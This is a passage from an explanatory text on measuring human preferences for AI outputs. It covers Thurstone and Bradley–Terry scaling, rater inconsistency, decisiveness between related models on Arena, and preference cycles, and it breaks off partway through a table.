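At the upper end, a 20% departure rate again corresponds to a repeat rate of about 68%. The two studies are too different for the match to mean much, but both suggest that people are inconsistent about close choices, though not random. The kidney study may overstate how consistent people are, because it included only those who passed every attention check and returned at least twice, fewer than a third of those who started.

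Some of the changes were probably not noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model of each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone don't show which, and either would be included in Thurstone's dispersion as variation around a fixed average.

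*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings and ratings given by the same person within a few minutes. Participants talked with four unnamed models at once, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. In 1,855 trials with 497 people, the highest-rated model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The correlation between the two orderings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.57. If there were no ties, this means that about 78% of pairs of models were in the same order. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the mismatches include any difference between what rankings and ratings measure.

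### Choices that people do not recognise

An experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice, seems to undermine human comparisons of AI outputs in general. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After some comparisons, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected.

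In 21% of the swapped trials, people justified their choice by praising features of the response on the screen, which they had just rejected. In 34.5%, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though the screen showed the other response. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match to either response. AI models first sorted the justifications, and people then checked the results manually.

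The experiment is good evidence that a written justification is an unreliable record of why someone chose a response, but much weaker evidence about the choice itself. Participants had read two unfamiliar texts, and the justification page showed only one, without its original label. A person could forget which text they had picked and still pick it again if they saw both. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, and lists retest stability as future work. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for training data, because ordinary annotation software records the choice before any such swap could happen.

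The finding casts doubt on a reassuring result from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. People who defend a response because they are told they chose it may also endorse a statement because it is labelled as theirs.

### Answers without preferences

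Researchers who retest judges assume the judges have a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who judge AI outputs often have none. They draw on survey research, in which respondents give opinions on questions they have never considered. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

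Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, the predecessor of PRISM-X, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

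The PRISM figure overstates the problem. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two responses were different, so the rater may have liked one better. Another pair had different prompts, and in 21 more, identical responses came from different models. That left 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected all 44 for their large gaps, so the cases can't show how common such swings are.

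The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts, three of which made the same request in different words. For those three pairs, raters scored the two wordings within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. With only three equivalent pairs, the percentages depend heavily on the wordings chosen.

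Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a low ratio means more consistent ratings. Raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with high ones.

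But some prompts within a theme are more harmful than others, so a rater who separates a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than one who treats both alike. The measure therefore can't distinguish erratic raters from discriminating ones. In simulations with panels of five, drawing only on the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only on the less consistent half flipped 11. Some of these flips would probably occur with any change of panel, because a prompt rated near the threshold can go either way. Verdicts do depend on who is on the panel, but the raters who were filtered out may still have had real opinions.

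Defenders of Thurstone's approach can reply that variable choices can still carry information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which Case V converts to a distance of 0.95 dispersions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that the same model can't detect answers with no preference behind them, or answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording.

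The reply is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. If people have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, they will split evenly, and the scale will correctly put the greetings in the same place. But if they instead choose by a cue, such as which answer is longer or on the left, the scale will treat that cue as quality.

### How much people disagree

Agreement between people who judge the same pairs varies widely across datasets. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelled 300 pairs of responses and agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Wu's participants chose the same response as the pair's original annotator in 56.1% of cases. Wu took the pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the company's annotators about 63% of the time.

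Agreement between people can be low even when no groups have opposing tastes. If everyone shared the same preferences but picked the better response in each pair only 75% of the time, two people would agree on 62.5% of pairs. That is close to the 63% in Anthropic's data, and it requires only slightly more inconsistency than the three-day retest found. To learn whether people also differ in lasting ways, researchers would need to measure how often people agree with each other and how often each person repeats their own choice on the same pairs. None of these studies measured both.

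Much recorded disagreement also involves ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers to 20 prompts, then dropped the person who agreed least with the rest, which raises the measured agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 among the other five. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a side. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one annotator called a tie and the other chose a side. In both studies, people disagreed more about whether a difference was worth reporting than about which item was better.

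### What one score hides

Inconsistency and hidden groups affect a score differently. If everyone reverses some of their choices at random, all preference shares move toward 50% and the gaps between scores shrink, but the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the choices are reversed. Wu confirmed much of this by reversing labels in the training data of two reward models. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved, on average, when about 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. But reversing every close pair is harsher than human indecision, because an undecided judge would get only about half of them wrong.

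When voters belong to hidden groups with different preferences, the ranking depends on how many voters come from each group. In the earlier example of the warm response A and the blunt response B, if 60% of voters prefer warmth, A wins 58% of the votes and Case V places it 0.29 units above B. But the distance is 1.81 for the voters who prefer warmth and −1.81 for those who prefer bluntness, so 0.29 describes neither group. If 60% of next month's voters prefer bluntness, B will rank above A even though neither response has changed.

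The more consistent group also gets more influence. Suppose 60% of people lean toward A but choose it only 60% of the time, while the other 40% choose B 90% of the time. B wins 60% of the votes, although most people prefer A. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. A consistent choice may reflect a stronger preference that deserves more weight, or it may come from a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer.

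A single score can also favour a compromise. Suppose response A has a scale value of 2 for half of the readers and 0 for the other half, and response B has the reverse. A moderately warm response C has a value of 1.2 for everyone. With dispersions of 1, C beats each of A and B with 54% of the vote, so it ranks first even though it is neither group's favourite. A developer who trains a model on the pooled votes will push it toward C for all users, although each half prefers a different answer. In other mixtures, pooling can produce circular preferences.

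Adding a term for differences between judges helps only if it matches how the judges actually differ. Liu, Lu and Sun use annotator scale factors in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. With these factors, all annotators share one reward and differ in how reliably they follow it. A factor can be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. If recorded characteristics of annotators, such as age, predicted who likes a warm tone and who dislikes it, the model could fit the two groups by giving one of them a negative factor, which would treat that group's taste as error.

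Another approach is to publish separate scores for different groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) did this for 28 models, with 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. In each conversation, a participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then chose between them. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties gave every AI model a general score, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

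Age affected the rankings more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, a 2025 model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small errors could move them several places. But that should affect all three comparisons, so it doesn't easily explain why the differences were larger for age.

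However, the participants chose their own topics. If older people ask about different things, a model that is weak on those topics will rank lower among them, even if people of all ages would judge any given answer alike. To separate differences in taste from differences in topic, Petrova and colleagues would have needed people of different ages to judge the same answers. Their method also detects only differences between the groups they chose to compare. Readers who like a warm tone may be spread evenly across ages, ethnicities and parties, in which case the group leaderboards would hide the split too. Petrova and colleagues reweighted the results to match the census, which makes the average more representative but still averages over such disagreements.

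PRISM-X treated every person as a group of one. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each participant's own ratings. Two years later, they invited 530 of the participants back to compare both models with an untuned model and one that received a description of the user. After seeing the first responses, people preferred the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model only 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale.

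Lasting differences between people may therefore be small compared with what they have in common. But each person's earlier ratings were few, inconsistent and only for answers of at most 50 words, so the training may have missed real differences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model also did so well because people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn from the prompt what kind of answer the person who wrote it is likely to want.

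## Why similar answers are told apart more sharply

Thurstone's law includes the correlation r between a judge's impressions of two items, which Case III, Case V and the Bradley–Terry model all treat as zero. Answers from closely related AI models often share strengths and faults, so zero is probably a poor estimate of r for those answers.

### What a shared fluctuation does to the votes

Suppose essay A lies one unit above essay B and both have dispersions of 1. The gap between their momentary positions has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), so the share of judgments in favour of A depends on r:

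| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 72% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 94% |

If a generous mood raises the judge's impression of both essays by half a unit, the gap between them doesn't change. The more of the variation in impressions comes from such moods, the higher the correlation r is and the less variation is left that could put B ahead. Contrast, where one essay seeming better makes the other seem worse, makes r negative, so the gap varies more and B comes out ahead more often.

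A correlation that was the same for every pair would matter little, since with equal dispersions it would only change the scale's unit. Correlations that differ between pairs are a bigger problem, and shared features can produce them. A judge's mood affects any two essays alike, whereas a shared feature affects only the essays that have it. For example, a judge who is tired of bullet points will mark down two answers that both use them, but can still see that one contains a mistake.

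Thurstone mentioned that setting r to 1 would simplify his equation, as setting it to 0 does. If r were 1 and the dispersions were equal, the perceived gap between two items would never vary, so judges would always pick the better one, however small its advantage. For near-copies, r is somewhere between 0 and 1.

### Two recordings of one symphony

Economists found the same problem in choices among three options. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a fixed strength and that people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. This is the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. It implies that in a larger set, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom.

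The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's rule in 1960, which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. Suppose a music lover chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of Debussy's quartet 60% of the time. A second, equally appealing recording of the Eighth then becomes available, by the same orchestra under another conductor. Under Luce's rule, the listener would now choose each Beethoven recording 37.5% of the time and Debussy 25%. Debreu expected the two Beethoven recordings to split the original 60% between them, leaving Debussy the most likely choice at about 40%.

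In *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) used drinks to illustrate the puzzle. Someone who usually chooses tea over coffee should not start choosing coffee more often than tea just because the tray holds two cups of coffee. They tested this with wagers instead of drinks.

Arena's voters see only two answers at a time, so a closer example is a story by the statistician Leonard Savage, recounted in *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023). A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately picks it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. No scale with one score per item and equal noise can reproduce this. If the plain bicycle and the pony have equal scores, the improvements must help as much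 against the pony as against the plain bicycle.

### Rectangles, celebrities and gambles

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo ran a visual version in 1969. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. In one set of three, which He and Natenzon reproduce, two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and inmates chose each half the time when comparing them. The third was slightly larger. Inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle of similar shape but only 67% of the time over the other. Case V converts these shares into distances of 1.47 and 0.62, although the third rectangle was larger than each of the others by the same amount.

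These three rectangles would also fit Case III if the differently shaped one had a larger dispersion. An experimenter could rule that out only by varying which shape is the odd one out, or by finding a pattern that dispersions can't produce.

Psychologists often test for such patterns with strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any scale with one score per item and equal noise satisfies it. David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people in 1971 which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, the choices broke the rule in 46% of possible triplets. In a 1961 experiment with gambles, Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt found violations in 25%. Sampling error alone produces some violations,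 and counting them doesn't show that similarity caused them.

A set of three gambles from 1992 gives clearer evidence that similarity matters. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70, so each was worth about 87 cents on average. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time, but A to C only 51% of the time. B and C have similar chances of winning, which may have made the difference in prizes stand out. However, people rated how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted those ratings into choices.

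If the shares are accurate, correlated noise can't explain them. He and Natenzon studied models in which the preference share depends on the gap in value divided by a measure of how different the two options are. Thurstone's law is one of these models, whatever the dispersions and correlations, as long as no correlation is perfect. They proved that a set of choices fits some such model exactly when it satisfies a milder rule, moderate stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if most choices favor A over B and B over C, the share choosing A over C must be larger than the smaller of those two shares, unless all three are equal. The choices between rectangles satisfy this rule, but the choices between gambles don't.

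Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini therefore proposed that people give more weight to one attribute when the options are alike on another. Shubatt and Yang's *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops the related idea that shared features make two options easier to compare even if their difference in value stays the same. Explanations based on correlated noise and on attention to differences predict the same votes for most pairs. For example, under both explanations, two AI answers that differ only in one wrong date are easy to compare.

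### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect on Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before they used any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry model:

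log-odds that i beats j = k(ui − uj)

The multiplier measures decisiveness, or how steeply a pair's win odds rise with the gap between its scores. Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, then estimated the scores and multipliers together. They repeated the analysis on a smaller release of votes from 2025:

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2025 |
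|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% preference into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, based on both models' results against the same other models. It won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct votes, ignoring ties. Chance would typically move that 64.7% by only about half a percentage point.

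Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting scores. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. The two agreed closely for unrelated pairs, with a slope of 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

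Launches are unlikely to have created a false effect. Arena shows new models often, and often against their predecessors, but unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Giving every model a new score each week left the multipliers for related models almost unchanged, as did adjusting for the difficulty, language and type of prompts. Unequal dispersions are also an unlikely explanation, because the models in the related pairs also appear in many of the unrelated pairs.

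The 2025 release had 135,634 votes on 53 models. Taken together, its multipliers differed from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004), but it had too few votes to estimate any single multiplier precisely. In MultiPref, a dataset in which researchers assigned the pairings at random, the multiplier was 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from the same lab. Both intervals included 1, and the estimates came from one pair of sizes and two same-lab pairs.

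### More ties and clearer wins

Related models also tied more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated models. One correlation could make two models both harder for people to separate and easier for them to rank.

Suppose a voter calls a tie whenever the gap between two answers seems smaller than 0.5 units, and one model is better by 0.3 units on average. If the voter's impressions of the two answers are uncorrelated and have dispersions of 1, 27% of votes are ties and the better model wins 61% of the rest. If the correlation is 0.5, the perceived gap varies less, so ties rise to 37% and the better model wins 67% of the remaining votes.

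Bakshi and colleagues instead kept all ties and gave them their own multipliers. Decisiveness was then 1.21 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.13 for models from the same lab. When they counted each tie as half a win, as Arena has done, the figures fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The effect appears under each rule, but the headline figure of 1.37 depends on leaving ties out.

Bakshi and colleagues measured how many words two models' answers shared, giving rare words more weight. In the 2025 release, voters' decisiveness rose by about 12% for each standard deviation increase in wording similarity, and family labels added almost no predictive power once wording was accounted for. In a 2024 release that included the answers, similar formatting predicted decisiveness best, and the family labels still improved the prediction. In both releases, similar meaning was a weaker predictor than similar wording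 or formatting. These are correlations across pairs of models, so they don't show that making two answers more alike would make voters more decisive.

### From decisiveness to a correlation

The multiplier can be converted into Thurstone's r. Let every model have the same dispersion, σ, and write ρ for the correlation within a related pair and ρ0 for the correlation within an unrelated one. The standard deviation of the gap is σ√(2(1 − ρ)) for the related pair and σ√(2(1 − ρ0)) for the unrelated one. At the same distance, the related pair's normal deviate is larger by the ratio of the two:

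k = √((1 − ρ0)/(1 − ρ))

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ0)/k²

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, the k of 1.37 for versions gives ρ = 1 − 1/1.37², or 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for models from the same lab. These values are approximate because Bakshi and colleagues estimated k with the logistic curve, while the derivation uses the normal curve. They are also probably too low, because unrelated models share training data and methods and so are probably correlated. If unrelated models had a correlation of 0.3, the figure for versions would rise to 0.63. By the same formula, the similarly shaped rectangles would have a correlation of about 0.82 if the differently shaped ones had none.

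The formula needs an assumed ρ0 because the correlations can't be estimated from votes on pairs. They can be estimated more directly from ratings. In PRISM, people rated up to four answers to their prompt on one screen, so Bakshi and colleagues could check whether someone who rated one answer unusually highly did the same for another. The correlation was 0.14 for unrelated models, 0.50 for versions of one model, 0.27 for sizes and 0.33 for models from the same lab, though the 0.50 comes from only two pairs of models. The 0.14 suggests that shared influences, such as a generous rater or a prompt that all the models handled well, outweighed contrast. Related models still had higher correlations after Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so generous raters alone don't explain the difference.

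### Where the correlation comes from

On Arena, the correlation can come from differences between voters, even if there is none within any one voter's judgment. Suppose half the voters prefer model A's long, structured answers to model B's plain ones by two units, and the other half prefer B's by two units. An updated model, A′, writes like A but is half a unit better for everyone. With dispersions of 1 and no correlation within any voter's judgment, A′ beats A in 64% of votes but B in only 55%, although its average advantage over each is half a unit. Related models share the features voters disagree about, so the disagreement cancels out when voters compare them.

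Prompts can have the same effect. If two versions of a model are both good at code and poor at poetry, the prompt's influence cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with other models. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to win and lose on the same topics, but using separate scores for each of 20 topics did not reduce the multipliers. Shared strengths within a topic could still contribute, which can't be checked with only one vote per prompt. The results are evidence against a simple inattention account, which predicts that votes on hard-to-separate pairs will be less decisive.

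To control the prompts and test Debreu's prediction itself, Bakshi and colleagues used AI judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models made 138,400 choices between two or three anonymous answers. In the main test, the judge saw answers from two sibling models and one unrelated model. In the control, an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one sibling's answer.

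Under Luce's axiom, the replacement should not change the odds of people or judges choosing the outsider over the first answer. Pooled over all prompts, those odds were about 10% higher when the sibling was present, with an interval from 5% to 17%. The sibling therefore took votes disproportionately from the first answer, as Debreu would have expected. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the increase was only about 3%, with an interval that included zero, and it was clear for just two of the four judges. Much of the pooled effect may therefore come from siblings doing well or badly on the same prompts. In people's choices in PRISM, the shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

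### What a correction changes

Correcting for decisiveness hardly alters the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes in the 2023–24 log were between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two siblings swapped places.

The correction matters more for the odds between related models, which a developer needs when deciding whether to replace a model with its successor. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues left out of the fit, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The multipliers reduced this error to about 4%. The full correction, which also allowed related models to tie more often, predicted held-out votes better than the plain model, but nearly all of that gain came from the change to how ties were handled.

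It is unclear whether the multipliers carry over to new models. Bakshi and colleagues estimated them from the 2023–24 log, froze them and used them to predict votes between relatives in the 2025 release. The gain in predicting winners was close to zero, and its interval included a loss. In similar tests on models released later in the 2023–24 log, the frozen multipliers tended to overcorrect. Even an ideal correction would have been hard to detect, because a 10% increase in decisiveness changes the typical predicted win rate between siblings by only about one percentage point.

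A developer can avoid the problem by asking people to compare the two versions directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the new version's win rate with a typical error of 3 points. When the new version was compared only with unrelated opponents, a plain Bradley–Terry estimate stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were collected.

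Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the correlations for 129 chatbots from votes alone, in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Their model gives each chatbot a variance and a position in a three-dimensional space. The variance of the gap between two chatbots is the sum of their individual variances plus the squared distance between their positions. The gap therefore varies less when two chatbots lie close together, which makes votes between them more decisive.

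The extra flexibility barely improved the fit. The Bradley–Terry model's average penalty per vote was 0.6351. It fell to 0.6346 when each chatbot had its own dispersion, and to 0.6342 when the model also included correlations, which added 516 parameters to the original 129. Ameli and colleagues measured these gains on the same data they used to estimate the parameters. On held-out votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that the covariance model improved predictions at most about a fifth as much as adding six parameters for family relations. It did worse than the plain model on pairs of chatbots whose comparisons were absent from the training votes. The votes contain too little information to show which pairs are unusual, whereas a list of model families provides that information in advance.

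Ameli and colleagues also report that rankings from models with and without covariance fell into separate groups, which seems to conflict with the stable order that Bakshi and colleagues found. Unequal dispersions may account for much of the change, because the rankings already separated when the models let dispersions differ without adding correlations. The leading chatbots kept their places under all the models.

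### Two answers from the same model

Reward models could have the same problem. Their training data often mix pairs of answers sampled from one model with pairs from different models, and the usual formula assumes people judge all of them equally decisively. If people separate near-copies more sharply, the formula will exaggerate the quality differences between near-copies relative to those between dissimilar answers. But a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt, so any part of the Arena effect that comes from siblings being strong on the same prompts should disappear. Only the part that comes from similar texts or differences between voters could remain.

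Bakshi and colleagues looked for that remainder in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, but they consider the test inconclusive. They estimated the quality of each summary, so that a model whose summaries varied widely in quality would not look more decisive for that reason. For two summaries from one model, k was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24). But when they fitted the training and validation data separately, k was only 1.02 and 1.08, neither clearly above 1. Votes were also less decisive when two summaries were closer in meaning, the reverse of the pattern on Arena. When they simulated data with a known multiplier, their estimate was sometimes off by about half the size of the effect they were looking for.

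An effect of that size would be hard to detect in any one pair. If comparisons with other responses implied that 65% of people would prefer one near-copy to the other, a k of 1.17 would raise the share to 67%. An experimenter would need more than 3,000 judgments of the pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the 65% were known exactly.

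## When preferences run in circles

A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a circular triad. No scale can reproduce all three choices, because A would have to lie both above and below C. Unequal dispersions and correlated impressions distort the distances on a scale but still leave each item a place on it, whereas a genuine cycle leaves at least one item without a place. However, indecisive judges also produce circular triads by accident, and a group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent.

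### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads when one judge compares every pair once. With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads. In every triad that isn't circular, one item beats both of the others. An item with a wins does this in a(a − 1)/2 triads, so the number of circular triads is

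d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2

Suppose a reader compares five responses in pairs. A beats the other four, and B beats C, D and E. But C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C. The win counts are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Of the ten triads, A beats the other two responses in six and B does so in three. The remaining triad, C, D and E, is circular.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus d divided by its largest possible value, where d is the number of circular triads (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). For n items, the maximum is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. With five items the maximum is 5, so a reader with one circular triad scores 0.8. If each of the five responses won two of its four comparisons, the reader would score 0.

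Someone who tossed a coin for every pair of five items would have an average coefficient of 0.5 rather than 0, because each of the ten triads would be circular with a probability of one quarter, giving 2.5 circular triads on average. They would make no circular triads 12% of the time, since 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers are consistent rankings. One round of judgments on five items is therefore too little to distinguish a consistent judge from a lucky guesser. It also can't show that a judge's preferences are circular, because anyone who can't tell three responses apart will put them in a circle a quarter of the time.

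### Three rules for noisy choices

With repeated judgments, the experimenter can look at proportions instead of single choices. Let p(A,B) be the share of judgments that favour A over B, and label the items so that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half. Stochastic transitivity has a weak form as well as the moderate and strong ones described earlier, and each puts a different lower limit on p(A,C):

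- Weak: p(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate: p(A,C) ≥ the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C)
- Strong: p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C)

Some authors, including He and Natenzon, make the moderate rule slightly stricter when shares are equal.

Case V and the Bradley–Terry model imply the strong rule, because A and C are at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair and the noise is the same for all three pairs.

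Under Case III the noise differs from pair to pair, but He and Natenzon's result implies that the moderate rule still holds. To see why, let d be the distance between two items and s the standard deviation of the gap between them, so that the share depends on d/s. The value of s for A and C is never more than the sum of the other two, so

(dAB + dBC)/sAC ≥ (dAB + dBC)/(sAB + sBC)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of dAB/sAB and dBC/sBC, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. Unequal dispersions and imperfect correlations can therefore break only the strong rule.

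The earlier example of three responses to one prompt fits this pattern. C beat B in 52.5% of judgments, B beat A in 76%, and C beat A in 65%. These shares break the strong rule, which requires at least 76% for C over A, but satisfy the moderate rule, which requires only 52.5%. If C had beaten A in only 51% of judgments, no set of dispersions and correlations could have explained the shares. Even then, the three responses could have had a fixed order of quality, with C and A unusually hard to compare.

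If C had beaten A in only 45% of judgments, the majorities would have formed a cycle and violated even the weak rule. In Thurstone's law, the gap between two items varies symmetrically around its average, so the item with the higher scale value always wins more than half the time, whatever the dispersions and correlations. A majority cycle therefore refutes every version of the law with fixed scale values. This result depends on the normal curve, because lopsided noise can create cycles. For example, some sets of dice are numbered so that each die usually beats the next, and the last usually beats the first.

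### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky set out to produce such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in chances between A and E is easy to see, so he expected many people to choose E over A.

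Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already showed this tendency. Each then judged every pair 20 times. Most showed the pattern he expected, and he concluded that their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. He again selected participants beforehand for a second experiment, in which they compared profiles of college applicants, and he found similar cycles.

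Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to bring out cycles, so his results can show that cycles occur but not how common they are. The statistical evidence was also weaker than it seemed. With 20 judgments of a pair, an observed share of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 50%. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. With the right one, only one of the eight participants clearly violated the weak rule.

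### Three consistent voters

A group can break the weak rule even if no member makes a circular choice. Suppose three readers judge three AI responses. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares about tone and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants brevity and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and a majority cycle like this one is often called a Condorcet cycle.

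A Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Differences in taste can make a group's preferences run in a circle even when each person ranks the outputs consistently, but they can only produce a cycle of limited strength. Any consistent ranking of three outputs agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The shares of people who agree with each statement must therefore add up to between 100% and 200%. Three readers who rank the outputs ABC, BCA and CAB reach the upper limit, because two of the three (67%) agree with each statement. If each share were 75%, the total would be 225%, and differences in taste could not fully explain the cycle.

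Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses this kind of reasoning to test explanations of milder violations. In an experiment with snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. The strong rule requires at least 84% for the last pair. One might conclude that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit. But Si shows that four groups with firm rankings would produce exactly these shares:

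| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
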